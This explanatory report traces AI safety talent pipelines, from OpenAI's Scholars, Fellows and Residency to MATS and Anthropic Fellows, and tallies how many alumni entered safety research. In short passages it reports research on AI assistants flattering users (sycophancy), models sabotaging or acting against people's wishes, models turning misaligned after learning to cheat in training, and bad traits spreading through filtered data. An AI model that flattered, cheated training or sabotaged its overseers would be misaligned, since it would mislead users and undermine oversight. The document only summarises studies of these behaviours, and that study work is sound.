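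The nine members of the 2021 class included Eloundou, Christina Kim and, almost certainly, Jonathan Ward. OpenAI called Kim a 2021 Scholar, and Ward was a Scholar who does not appear in any of the three earlier classes. Kim, who already worked in the field as a machine-learning engineer before the program, measured how well language models transfer what they learn from one language to another. It is unconfirmed which members did the projects on safety and summarization.

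### Kamal Ndousse, from Scholar to Fellow to Anthropic

OpenAI said in 2018 that a fellowship or residency could be the next step for people who had decided to join the field. Three Scholars are known to have become Fellows: Christine McLeavey in 2018, Kamal Ndousse in 2020, and Ward, probably in 2021. Together the two programs lasted nine months to a year, about as long as a Google residency, and a Scholar could leave after the first if the work didn't suit them.

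According to his website, Ndousse became a Scholar in February 2020, a Fellow that September and an Anthropic employee in April 2021. He was more experienced than OpenAI's description of its Scholars as "relative newcomers" suggests. He had a degree in mathematics and physics from MIT, and had worked as a machine-learning engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and as a research scientist at the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit.

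As a Scholar he worked with Natasha Jaques, who had also mentored Rhodes, on whether agents can learn by watching other agents. In some tasks an agent earns a reward so rarely that it may wander for a long time and learn nothing. An agent that shares its surroundings with an expert could learn faster by watching where the expert goes, but ordinary training often fails to produce this behavior. Ndousse and his co-authors also trained the learner to predict what it would observe next. To predict well, the learner has to keep track of the expert, and this helped it learn to use the expert's behavior. Agents trained this way did better than agents that learned alone, and could follow experts in new tasks without more training.

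The work won a best-paper award at a workshop in November 2020, and ICML accepted it for its 2021 conference, with Ndousse as first author. He had begun the project as a Scholar about a year earlier, and the paper gave him one of the standard ML credentials. His case shows how much a short program like this could do for someone who was already a capable engineer. The paper was about helping agents learn, though, so it was not safety work.

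As a Fellow, he also worked outside safety, on a team that studied open-endedness, which means building systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Ndousse and Cathy Yeh, a Scholar in the same class, later co-wrote *Evolution through Large Models* with members of that team. In the paper's method, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and a search procedure keeps the useful ones.

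Ndousse was still a Fellow or had just finished when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020. He joined their new company, Anthropic, four months later. He probably met some of its founders at OpenAI, but his website doesn't explain how he got the job.

He first built systems for training language models by reinforcement learning. His papers show that these systems were for research on human feedback, so this counts as safety work. By December 2021 he had co-authored *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. He was then the third author of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which applied the human-feedback method to a conversational assistant. The researchers mostly left honesty aside because they thought other methods might teach it more efficiently than human feedback alone.

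Ndousse also contributed to *Constitutional AI*, which used a language model to supply some of the judgments the method requires. Human judgments are expensive, and it is hard to make sure that a large collection of them reflects what the people in charge want.

He did no safety work in the program but had moved into safety within two years. It is less certain whether safety was his main work in February 2025, five years after he entered. His website lists AI safety among his subjects and describes his job as getting language models to behave in "safe and useful" ways, but the page is undated and its newest paper is from December 2022. He is probably a lasting safety researcher, but the confirmed count excludes him.

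The two programs gave him a research record in reinforcement learning and placed him at OpenAI just as a group of safety researchers was leaving to found a company that needed people with that skill. The Scholars program probably was not the source of his interest in safety, since neither of his projects at OpenAI was about it.

### Two other Scholars who became Fellows

Ward took a more direct route to a safety team. When OpenAI replaced both programs with a residency, it announced that he would return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on its Alignment team. He said that a mentor, good infrastructure and the company of other researchers had helped him "acquire a research taste" and reach interesting questions faster. Research taste is judgment about which questions are worth pursuing, and people normally acquire it during a PhD.

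If Ward started as planned, he was doing safety work within two years of becoming a Scholar. His later work is unconfirmed. LLMpeople's *Jonathan Ward*, a directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, describes him as an OpenAI research scientist "working on general intelligence", but that phrase could cover almost anything at the company, and a directory is weak evidence. OpenAI hired Ward straight onto a safety team, whereas Ndousse moved into safety work at another company and seems to have stayed in it.

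McLeavey, the pianist in the first class, went through the same two programs without doing any safety work. She had studied online for about a year before applying. As a Scholar, she first used a soccer simulation to study how agents cooperate, then turned to music. She converted pieces of music into sequences of numbers that recorded the composer, the tempo, and when each note began and ended, and trained a model to predict the next number. The model could then generate a new piece by repeatedly choosing a likely next number.

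She continued this project, MuseNet, as a Fellow. OpenAI hired her whole class of Fellows, and she later worked on Jukebox, a model that generated audio, including singing.

### Who moved into safety

The table covers the eight Scholars whose later careers are best documented. The five-year mark fell in June 2023 for the first class, February 2025 for the third and October 2025 for the last.

| Scholar | Class | Safety work as a Scholar? | Within two years? | Main work after five years? | Latest confirmed work |
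|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christine McLeavey | 2018 | No | No | Probably not | Managed OpenAI's Multimodal team, September 2022 |
| Pamela Mishkin | 2020 | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Co-author of the InstructGPT paper, 2022 |
| Kamal Ndousse | 2020 | No | Yes | Probably | Training language models at Anthropic, page undated |
| Alethea Power | 2020 | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, September 2022 |
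| Katarina Slama | 2020 | No | Almost certainly | Unconfirmed | Co-author of the InstructGPT paper, 2022 |
| Tyna Eloundou | 2021 | Partly | Yes | Unconfirmed | Technical staff at OpenAI, page undated |
| Christina Kim | 2021 | No | Yes, in part | Unconfirmed | Software engineer at OpenAI, 2021 |
| Jonathan Ward | 2021 | Unconfirmed | Very likely | Unconfirmed | Joining OpenAI's Alignment team, 2022 |

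Four of the eight did safety work through OpenAI's research on human feedback. Leike's author list for the InstructGPT paper includes both Mishkin and Slama. The company's Alignment team ran the project, so it counts as safety research, though it also improved the company's product. Slama had spent her time as a Scholar trying to predict epileptic seizures from brain recordings. The paper came out about 25 months after her class began, just past the two-year mark, but a project with 20 authors must have started well before that.

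Kim and Eloundou co-authored the paper on WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, and Cobbe also contributed to it. John Schulman discussed that work on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. At the end of 2021, Kim worked on OpenAI's Applied AI team, which turned the company's research into products. One research paper does not show that safety was a large part of her work, so the answer to the two-year question for her is only a partial yes.

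Eloundou's case is stronger. When OpenAI introduced her at an event for women in technology in September 2022, she was on the policy research team and had built safety evaluations and worked on a tool for detecting harmful text (transcript in Girl Geek X, 2022). She had also studied the economic effects of the company's models, which does not count as safety work. In her talk she explained why people had found GPT-3, the language model behind InstructGPT, so awkward to use. It had learned only to continue text, so it might answer a request for a short poem about a wise frog with more requests for poems. Training on human judgments fixed much of this, but she warned that a model that tried to be useful at any cost would also follow malicious instructions.

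Power, who spoke at the same event, had no contacts in AI research before coming to OpenAI. They had wanted to work in AI since about 2012 but assumed they would need a degree in it. At an OpenAI dinner in 2019, a recruiter told them they didn't and suggested the Scholars program. Power got in through a public event, while the interns Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda had come through effective altruism or people who worked on safety. McLeavey mentored Power, and OpenAI made Power three job offers afterward.

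Power took a job on a team that trained networks to reason and do mathematics. Networks that learned arithmetic from a small set of examples usually memorized the answers, scoring 100 percent on the examples and close to zero on new problems. More training normally made no difference. The team got its best-known result after a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop an experiment. A week later, the network could solve the new problems as well.

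The researchers repeated the result many times and called it "grokking". One of their tasks was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 11 plus 3 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Theirs had 97 hours. Inside a network that had learned the task, they found the numbers arranged in a circle. That finding is interpretability, but the rest of the paper is about how networks learn, so it is only partly safety work. Power's project on GPT-2's grammar is the better reason for the yes in the table. Whether safety ever became their main work is unconfirmed.

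Seven of the eight therefore did at least some safety work within two years, a much higher share than in the first class of Fellows. Timing explains part of the difference, since the last two classes arrived when human feedback was becoming central to OpenAI's language models. The sources also overrepresent people who did such work, because author lists are among the few easy ways to find former Scholars.

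### The other Scholars

Including Yeh, nine of the 32 Scholars have a confirmed job or publication after the program. At least five of them (McLeavey, Power, Eloundou, Kim and Ward) took permanent jobs at OpenAI, and Mishkin and Slama probably did too. In late 2021 OpenAI said that its Scholars and Fellows programs had together led to more than 20 full-time hires over three years, about a sixth of its technical staff. That total includes all six Fellows who started in fall 2018, but OpenAI did not give separate figures for the two programs.

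None of the nine is confirmed to have become a lasting safety researcher. The later careers of the other 23 are unconfirmed, so they can't be counted either way. They include all eight members of the 2019 class. Two of the 23, Orbay and 2019 class member Brown, did projects on safety subjects.

When the first class finished, OpenAI reported that all eight scholars were going on to work or teach in machine learning. Martins had planned to start graduate school at the University of Illinois, for a master's in computer science and a doctorate in linguistics. Shumba had a company to return to, and Rhodes was on her way to becoming a machine-learning engineer. OpenAI promised a case study of the class to help other organizations start similar programs, but it does not seem to have published one.

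## Direct hiring after self-study, and whether the programs made the difference

OpenAI paid its Scholars to study deep learning for three to six months. In the year the program began, Daniel Ziegler studied for about six weeks without a stipend and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Catherine Olsson had joined the lab two years earlier, after leaving a neuroscience PhD. Their careers give some idea of what the programs' participants might have done without them.

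### Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler studied computer science at MIT, where he worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. He helped prove that a file system would never lose its users' data. Stanford then admitted him to a machine-learning PhD although he had almost no experience in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks. He told Wiblin and Harris that he would have had a lot of catching up to do, and that he had no safety research plan of his own that he believed in. Two weeks of a PhD can't have taught him much, though it gave him a standard ML credential on paper.

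Ziegler decided to seek a job as a research engineer and asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning that Joshua Achiam had compiled. Ziegler and a housemate got through 20 to 30 of them, spending about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it. They also reimplemented a handful of the main algorithms. Olsson, who later used Ziegler's preparation as the case study in her 80,000 Hours guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), thought reimplementing the algorithms mattered more than the reading.

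Some of these were versions of Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Others were policy-gradient methods, like those OpenAI later taught in *Spinning Up in Deep RL*. The two of them spent two to ten days on each algorithm, trying it on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, before moving on to Atari games.

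They spent much of the time finding mistakes, including a week on one bug. Their program gave the agent a bonus for varying its actions, so that it would not settle on one strategy too early, but the agent settled anyway. Turning the bonus up as far as it would go changed nothing, so they knew it was not reaching the network. The cause was a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that ignored one of its inputs when calculating how to adjust the network. They also found that small details of how OpenAI's code prepared the game images affected the score more than some of their bugs did.

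OpenAI's interview tested the same skill, writing learning algorithms and getting them to work. Ziegler got offers from OpenAI and MIRI. He started at OpenAI in May 2018, the month the lab called for applications to its first Fellows class. The Fellows would spend two paid months on roughly the same study he had just done.

He did not think just anyone could do it in six weeks. He and his housemate had sometimes worked 12 hours a day, he knew people at OpenAI, and he still had gaps in the basics that he "sort of skated by on" in the interviews. The housemate did much of the same work, but the result is unconfirmed.

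### From engineer to team leader

Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that he wanted to move from carrying out other people's ideas to developing his own. According to METR's *Daniel Ziegler*, he spent three years at OpenAI working on human feedback and GPT-3, then two at Redwood Research, a safety research organization in Berkeley. By August 2022 he led Redwood's adversarial training team and was first author of its main paper (Filan 2022, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*).

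The team wanted to know whether training could make a system almost always avoid one kind of disaster. They used injuries in fan fiction as a stand-in for the disaster. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation that introduced a new injury. Contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. This was slow, so the team also had GPT-3 reword existing examples, which people only had to check. The team then trained the classifier on its mistakes.

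Ziegler called the outcome "a little bit disappointing". The classifier got better at resisting the attacks it had trained on, but it would probably still miss others, and the adversarial training did not make it measurably more reliable on ordinary text. Still, the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, giving Ziegler a first-author paper at one of the field's main conferences four years after his six weeks of study.

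He later led research on AI agents at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and then moved to Anthropic. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) named him and Evan Hubinger as the internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed whether the company's models might act against people's wishes in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The latest paper in the bibliography *Daniel M. Ziegler*, from November 2025, is about models that become misaligned after learning to cheat in training. His job in 2026 is unconfirmed. He counts as a lasting safety researcher because he did safety work at both Redwood and METR and was at one of them in May 2023.

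### Olsson's less direct path

Olsson spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University, which she found solitary and slow. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project for the afternoons and evenings. She moved to San Francisco before she had an offer, and the lab hired her as a software engineer. OpenAI later listed her among its former interns, so the trial may have led to an internship first, in which case she was not strictly a direct hire.

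At OpenAI, Olsson worked on projects including Dota 2. An agent that trains by playing against itself breaks even on average, so its results don't show whether it is improving. She helped build a system that played each version of the agent against earlier and later ones and tracked how often it won. She began safety work only when she joined Ian Goodfellow's adversarial machine learning team at Google Brain, where she learned TensorFlow on the job.

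By July 2020, Catherine Olsson had left research engineering for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk (Collins, 2020, *Catherine Olsson '08*). Two years later she was on Anthropic's technical staff and gave an interview about interpretability (Kurenkov, 2022, *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*). *Catherine Olsson*, an LLMpeople directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, still lists her at Anthropic but is weak evidence of what she does there now. Her five-year mark fell in 2021, between her foundation job and the confirmed interpretability work, so the confirmed count excludes her, although she is probably a lasting safety researcher.

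Both credited luck. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that if she had quit her PhD in a different year, OpenAI would not have been hiring people like her.

### What the hiring teams wanted

In late 2018, several safety groups could not find enough engineers. MIRI wanted as many as it could get, with or without machine-learning experience, and expected to hire about ten in the following year. Ought, which studied how people could answer hard questions by splitting them into parts, wanted people interested in functional programming and compilers. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI asked for some machine-learning experience but would consider applicants with little of it if they were strong in other areas. Several of its best applicants had doubted that they were worth considering.

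OpenAI's safety team hired quickly. Ziegler was its first research engineer, a second joined about four months later, and a third was due within weeks. None of the six members of the first Fellows class is known to have joined that team. The second and third engineers' backgrounds are unconfirmed, so they may have had the usual credentials.

The direct route did not work for everyone. Ziegler mentioned "a couple of people" who had done trials with the team and were good software engineers, but who found machine learning too painful and gave it up.

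Olsson's guide for 80,000 Hours ranked residencies last, behind even engineering jobs outside safety, but she spoke more favorably of them in the interview. She suggested a PhD for people who needed to work closely with an experienced researcher for years, a residency for those who could manage with one year, and an engineering job for those who wanted to start immediately. This made a residency a fallback for a good engineer, but not necessarily for someone who wanted to learn how to choose research questions.

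By 2021 the shortage had changed. GPT-3 had given safety researchers a system worth experimenting on, but the experiments ran on custom software, sometimes millions of lines of it. In a February 2022 update to the guide, 80,000 Hours said the need for engineers was even greater and pointed readers to an appeal by Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic. Jones looked for applicants who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. He also asked people what they thought about AI and the future, and hoped for a considered answer.

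Every engineer at Anthropic at the time had been a very good software engineer before coming to AI safety. Neither rebuilding a few algorithms in six weeks nor a residency designed to teach research would have given anyone that skill. Experienced engineers probably needed the programs less in 2021 than in 2018.

### Choosing people who would have succeeded anyway

Google and OpenAI accepted just over 1% of applicants to their early residency and Scholars classes. People who can get through such tight selection have a good chance of finding another way into the field. If they do well later, the program may have helped them, or they may have succeeded without it.

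The two invented programs below each have 1,000 applicants and 20 places.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Would have entered safety research without the program | 14 | 2 |
| Entered safety research after the program | 16 | 8 |
| Success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Extra safety researchers | 2 | 6 |

Program A has twice the other program's success rate but adds a third as many researchers, because it picks people who hardly need it. An outsider can count a program's participants and see what they did afterward, but its effect also depends on how many would have entered the field anyway, which nobody can observe.

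Comparing participants with rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem, because program staff choose the applicants who look most promising. Suppose 49 of Program A's 980 rejected applicants, or 5 percent, enter safety research by other routes, compared with 80 percent of its 20 participants. Most of the difference in their chances was there before the program began.

It is better to compare a program's participants with the applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 16 of 20 participants entered the field, and 14 of 20 near-miss applicants did so anyway, the program probably added about two researchers, although a difference that small could easily be chance. Drawing lots among equally good finalists over several years would give more reliable evidence. None of the labs seems to have tried this, or to have published what happened to the people it turned down.

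Ziegler's and Olsson's cases show that some people would have entered the field without a program, at least among MIT computer science graduates who knew people at OpenAI. Some program participants had equally strong backgrounds. Kamal Ndousse and Christina Kim, for example, had worked as machine-learning engineers before they became Scholars, and either could plausibly have done what Ziegler did. Olsson guessed that most software developers could make the switch. But two successes can't establish how often people succeed, and Ziegler doubted that many had tried.

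Bringing someone into the field two years early is useful even if they would have got there eventually, and a five-year count misses this benefit. A program's value also depends on who would otherwise have filled the job. Ziegler thought that without him the safety team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least six months. If a lab can easily hire someone just as good, helping one particular person get the job does much less for the field.

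### Who could afford to study alone

The best counterargument is that a stipend or salary matters most to people who cannot stop earning. Ziegler said he had been in a "pretty privileged position" to spend a couple of months trying. Olsson thought many software engineers were held back by a lack of time and freedom to retrain rather than a lack of ability.

Her guide estimates that learning to build and debug the algorithms takes at least 200 hours. That is five weeks of full-time work, or 40 weeks for someone whose job and children leave five hours a week. She suggested asking an employer for time to learn machine learning, or applying for a grant from the effective altruism movement, which accepted applications only at certain times. The few people who became Scholars received a monthly stipend, which was more dependable than either option.

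The other benefits varied by program and over time. Google sponsored residents' visas, but the Scholars program took only people who could already work in the United States. In 2018 a beginner could learn a lot with a laptop and some rented processors, so a lack of computing power was not a great obstacle. It must have become a bigger obstacle as research moved to large language models, which almost nobody could train at home.

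Former Scholars' accounts only partly support the reply. Alethea Power applied only after an OpenAI recruiter explained that AI research did not require a degree. That is strong evidence that the program's outreach changed a career, though the obstacle was a mistaken belief that a free guide like Olsson's might have corrected. Jonathan Ward credited mentors, infrastructure and the company of other researchers. Christine McLeavey had found a way to study online without a stipend before she applied. None of the three is known to have said that the money made the difference.

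Alumni may not be the best judges of whether the programs made the difference, because those who speak publicly mostly did well and they can't know what they would have done otherwise. Alumni surveys of later programs have the same weakness. Nobody seems to have asked the people who could not afford to study and did not get a place, though they could best say how much the money mattered.

Ward's answer does fit what the teams were short of. Olsson said in 2018 that her group at Google Brain had more than enough work for newcomers but too few experienced people to train them. Someone studying alone can get a reading list from an experienced researcher, as Ziegler did from Amodei, but not a year of their attention. A residency provides that year of attention, but it takes hours the researcher could have spent training a new permanent colleague.

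## From 2021, the OpenAI Residency and fellowships devoted to safety

In late 2021 OpenAI announced that a six-month Residency would replace its Scholars and Fellows programs. Residents would work on a research team's current projects, so the time mentors spent teaching them would also advance the team's own work. The first class started in April 2022. Around the same time, outside the labs, the MATS program began pairing newcomers with experienced safety researchers. By 2026 it had admitted more than 600 people.

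### From coursework to live projects

Fellows had spent their first two months on a curriculum, and Scholars had studied before completing their own projects. OpenAI moved away from "curriculum-based learning" with the Residency. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the aim was to teach the most important practical skills as quickly as possible.

In OpenAI's recorded discussion *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), Christina Kim, a Scholar in the last class who later mentored a resident, said she thought OpenAI had made the change partly because Scholars each did their own research, which she described as "a little bit more isolated" than joining a team. She had liked going through the program with eight other people who were struggling with the same things. Residents later had less of that shared experience, because OpenAI stopped admitting them in classes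 and let them start whenever a team needed someone.

The Residency paid much better than the Scholars program. Residents were salaried employees, and by 2024 they earned $210,000 a year, or about $105,000 for six months. The last class of Scholars had received $60,000 for the same length of time. Scholars could work from home, but residents had to move to San Francisco, and OpenAI sponsored visas and helped them relocate. Unlike the Scholars program, the Residency was not reserved for underrepresented groups, though OpenAI promised a "special effort" to hear from them.

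The residency at first had two tracks, one for software engineers and one for people with a research record in another science. OpenAI required no particular degree or work history, but the interviews were hard. Jackie Hehir, the program's manager, said in an August 2024 session for applicants, later posted online by OpenAI, that residents had to meet a technical standard as high as the one for permanent staff. The interviews tested mathematics and programming instead of advanced machine learning, because otherwise OpenAI would mostly have admitted people already in the field. OpenAI had hired professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics.

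Each resident had a mentor and a manager. The manager decided whether to offer a permanent job, so residents could ask the mentor basic questions without worrying about the impression they made. They worked closely with the mentor for the first two or three months, starting with an introductory project, and then took on a larger one. They presented their work halfway through and again at the end.

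Hehir matched residents with teams across OpenAI's research, from video generation to language models, so the Residency was not a safety program. Some applicants told her they were passionate about safety, but placements also depended on which teams had room. OpenAI has not published how many residents joined a safety team.

### More than 20 hires in three years

OpenAI credited its "mentorship programs" with more than 20 full-time hires in three years, or one in six of its technical staff, which implies a technical staff of roughly 125. One in six is a large share for programs aimed at people new to AI research, but OpenAI did not say how many participants it had hired them from.

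The known classes included 32 Scholars and, across the first two Fellows classes, 12 Fellows. Christine McLeavey was almost certainly in both groups, which leaves 43 people. If OpenAI hired 21 of them, it hired roughly 49 percent.

But OpenAI kept taking Fellows after those two classes. If there were four more classes of six, they would add 22 people, because two of the later Fellows, Kamal Ndousse and Jonathan Ward, are already among the 32 Scholars. The total would then be 65, and the rate would fall to 32 percent. The true rate was probably between a third and a half.

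Even that range depends on how OpenAI counted. "More than 20" is a minimum, and it may leave out anyone hired straight from the first Scholars class in summer 2018, because the three-year period began late that year. "Mentorship programs" may include internships. The total may also include people who had left, such as Sam McCandlish, a Fellow whom OpenAI had hired but who had already gone to Anthropic. If it does, program alumni were less than a sixth of the remaining staff.

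Known participants account for about 14 of the hires: all six Fellows from fall 2018, McCandlish and Karl Cobbe from the class before, and six more Scholars, two of whom are only probable. At least seven hires are therefore missing from the record. Of the 14, only Ward is known to have joined OpenAI's Alignment team directly. The programs were a good source of staff, but most of the known jobs were in other kinds of research.

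### Who got an offer

Brydon Eastman, a former resident with a doctorate in mathematics who had modeled the spread of cancer, estimated in the 2024 discussion that about half his class got permanent jobs. He thought those who got offers differed mostly in how readily they got things done. They tried things early and learned from the failures, while some other residents, especially former academics, spent too long perfecting an idea mathematically before they had any result. Eastman was describing one class, did not give its size, and had received an offer himself.

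Hehir described the odds more favorably, saying the conversion rate was very high, though OpenAI did not aim for 100 percent because it knew it was taking risks on people. Everyone who had been offered a job had accepted. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that OpenAI took about 30 residents a year and that nearly all who performed well got an offer. The claim about offers is close to true by definition, since managers make offers to the people they think have performed well. OpenAI does not seem to have published a conversion rate.

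Even at Eastman's rate, 30 residents a year would produce about 15 hires, compared with about seven a year from the Scholars and Fellows programs. Because every resident who received an offer accepted it, the strongest residents stayed at OpenAI, at least at first, and the Residency probably sent few of its best people to safety teams elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Residency 2026* posting was for people with "steep growth potential", such as self-taught engineers, startup founders and scientists from other fields. OpenAI offered $18,300 a month plus equity. In 2021 it had called the program a pathway to a full-time role, but now it said only that "some Residents" might be considered for one, depending on their performance and the needs of the business. The job site Built In San Francisco removed the posting on January 6, 2026, and OpenAI does not seem to have advertised another round since. That would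 be a change from the two or three rounds a year that Hehir described in 2024, but OpenAI has not announced that the program is over.

### MATS

MATS is a nonprofit whose participants, called fellows, do not work for a lab. They spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London, meeting a mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, which about 80 percent of recent applicants received, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

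Some of the mentors had been interns in the earlier programs. Evan Hubinger mentored four of the alumni profiled in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, and Neel Nanda mentored another. Former interns like them now ease the shortage of mentors that Catherine Olsson described in 2018.

In a project that MATS features, fellow Meg Tong and researchers including McCandlish and Ndousse studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. They found it in five assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that, in the human judgments used to train such systems, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Training on human feedback was therefore probably part of the cause.

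In summer 2026, the latest cohort with a published size, MATS had about 2,200 applicants, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About one in 18 applicants got a place. For autumn 2026, MATS offered fellows $5,000 a month, a computing budget of $8,000 a month, housing, meals and travel. For the 12 weeks of summer 2027, it is offering $19,200, plus $24,000 for computing.

Applicants don't need experience in AI safety, but it helps. In summer 2026, MATS ranked applicants for its largely experimental "empirical" track with this formula:

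Score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 if a person's experience directly matched the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants would both get 80 on every skill, the one with directly relevant experience scores 80 overall and the one from a distant field scores 64. Mentors considered only about 600 applicants, so a gap of 16 points could easily decide whether someone was among them.

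Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, discussed admissions in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. In the introduction, the host describes some tangible research output as a requirement "for practical purposes". In 2026, someone who met only the entry requirements for the first Scholars class would have had to do some research alone before MATS was a realistic option.

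In August 2026 MATS also launched a Residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and will take up to 30 people a year. Unlike Google's and OpenAI's residencies, it is for experienced researchers. Its first residents start in early 2027.

### Three counts of MATS alumni

MATS has published three sets of figures on what its alumni do. The first came from a 2024 survey of alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. The survey received responses from 72 people, or 46 percent of those alumni. Of the respondents, 78 percent were doing alignment research, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent independently. One respondent was working on making AI more capable.

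The low response rate makes the survey's result uncertain. The 72 respondents were 46 percent of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all, and 56 of the respondents (78 percent) said they did alignment research. The true share was 36 percent if none of the nonrespondents did such research, and 90 percent if all of them did. It was more likely below 78 percent than above it, because people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

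"Independently" also covers some people in precarious situations. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs "for years now" and found living on short grants too stressful. That 29 percent therefore probably includes some people who don't have a career in safety.

In the same survey, MATS found that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that most of the others needed or wanted some pay. The stipend in 2023 was $4,800 a month. The survey left out anyone who could not afford to apply.

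The second count comes from a 2025 survey of alumni from all MATS cohorts. MATS received 123 replies but did not give a response rate. In a table covering 106 of the respondents, between 83 and 100 percent of each cohort worked at an AI safety organization. The table's categories must overlap, because 94 percent of the newest cohort worked at a safety organization and 100 percent at a leading AI lab. The accompanying summary gives a lower range for safety organizations, starting at 50 percent. Several cohorts had ten respondents or fewer. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply and that readers should treat the results as an upper bound.

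The third figure, which MATS now advertises, is that 75 percent of alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". MATS does not explain how it counted them. In 2024 it said it was looking up each person's job from public information because the survey was incomplete, so the figure may come from that work. If so, it is better evidence than either survey. An earlier MATS announcement put the share at about 80 percent.

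### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic Fellows program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work on safety research for six months. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic has not published the size of its latest cohort. Anthropic researchers propose projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with them.

In one project, fellows studied how a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student developed the same preference. Bad behavior spread the same way, even after careful filtering of the data. Traits passed from teacher to student only when both models started from the same base model.

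Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*), or about $65,000 over four months. It also provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows need no PhD, publications or machine learning experience, but they must have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them.

Anthropic says that more than 35 percent of its past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at the company. That is within the range estimated above for OpenAI's Scholars and Fellows, a third to a half, but the OpenAI estimate includes people hired for all kinds of work, including music generation. Anthropic has also helped many fellows into safety work elsewhere, so the total share working in safety must be higher, but it has not published that share or an alumni survey.

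OpenAI started its own program for safety research, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls it a pilot, and it runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. Unlike the Fellows of 2018, the new fellows remain outsiders, without access to OpenAI's internal systems. They receive mentoring from OpenAI staff, a monthly stipend and credit for using its models. They can work remotely or in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the stipend or the number of places, and the program has no alumni yet.

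| Program | Latest known size | Length | Pay | Published share of alumni in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Residency | About 30 a year | Six months | $18,300 a month plus equity | None |
| MATS | About 120, summer 2026 | 10–12 weeks | $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, autumn 2026 | 75%, method not stated |
| Anthropic Fellows | More than 200 since early 2025 | Four months | $3,850 a week | More than 35% at Anthropic alone |
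| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not published | Almost five months | Stipend, amount not published | None yet |

### Comparing them with the earlier programs

A high share of participants working on safety afterward, such as MATS's 75 percent, is partly a result of who applied. People apply to MATS because it offers full-time safety research, and Anthropic looks for fellows who are keen to do that work and "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks". Most Google residents and OpenAI Fellows had never said they wanted to work on safety, so the small number known to have gone into it does not show that those earlier programs were badly designed.

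There are also far more jobs than in 2018, when OpenAI's safety team had about six people. If three-quarters of the 120 MATS fellows from summer 2026 stay in the field, they will need about 90 positions. No program in 2018 could have placed that many people in safety research in one summer. MATS alumni have since joined dozens of organizations, including several founded by other alumni, such as Apollo Research. Even so, Kidd's interviewer described the field as still hard to break into.

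The definitions also differ. MATS has tracks in policy, biosecurity and founding organizations, so its 75 percent may include people who do no technical safety research. Counting such people would have raised the earlier programs' totals too.

Only 20 percent of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey had a PhD in any subject, though others were partway through one, so this kind of work did not require a finished doctorate. Mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value for 72 percent, and 82 percent said the same of their peers. Ward had said much the same about OpenAI's programs, which makes it more plausible that contact with other researchers was also what helped people in the earlier programs.

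None of these figures measures how many people stay. The 2024 survey reached people between about six months and two and a half years after they started. MATS's first participants, who started in the winter of 2021–22, are only now reaching five years, and the first Anthropic fellows will not do so until 2030.
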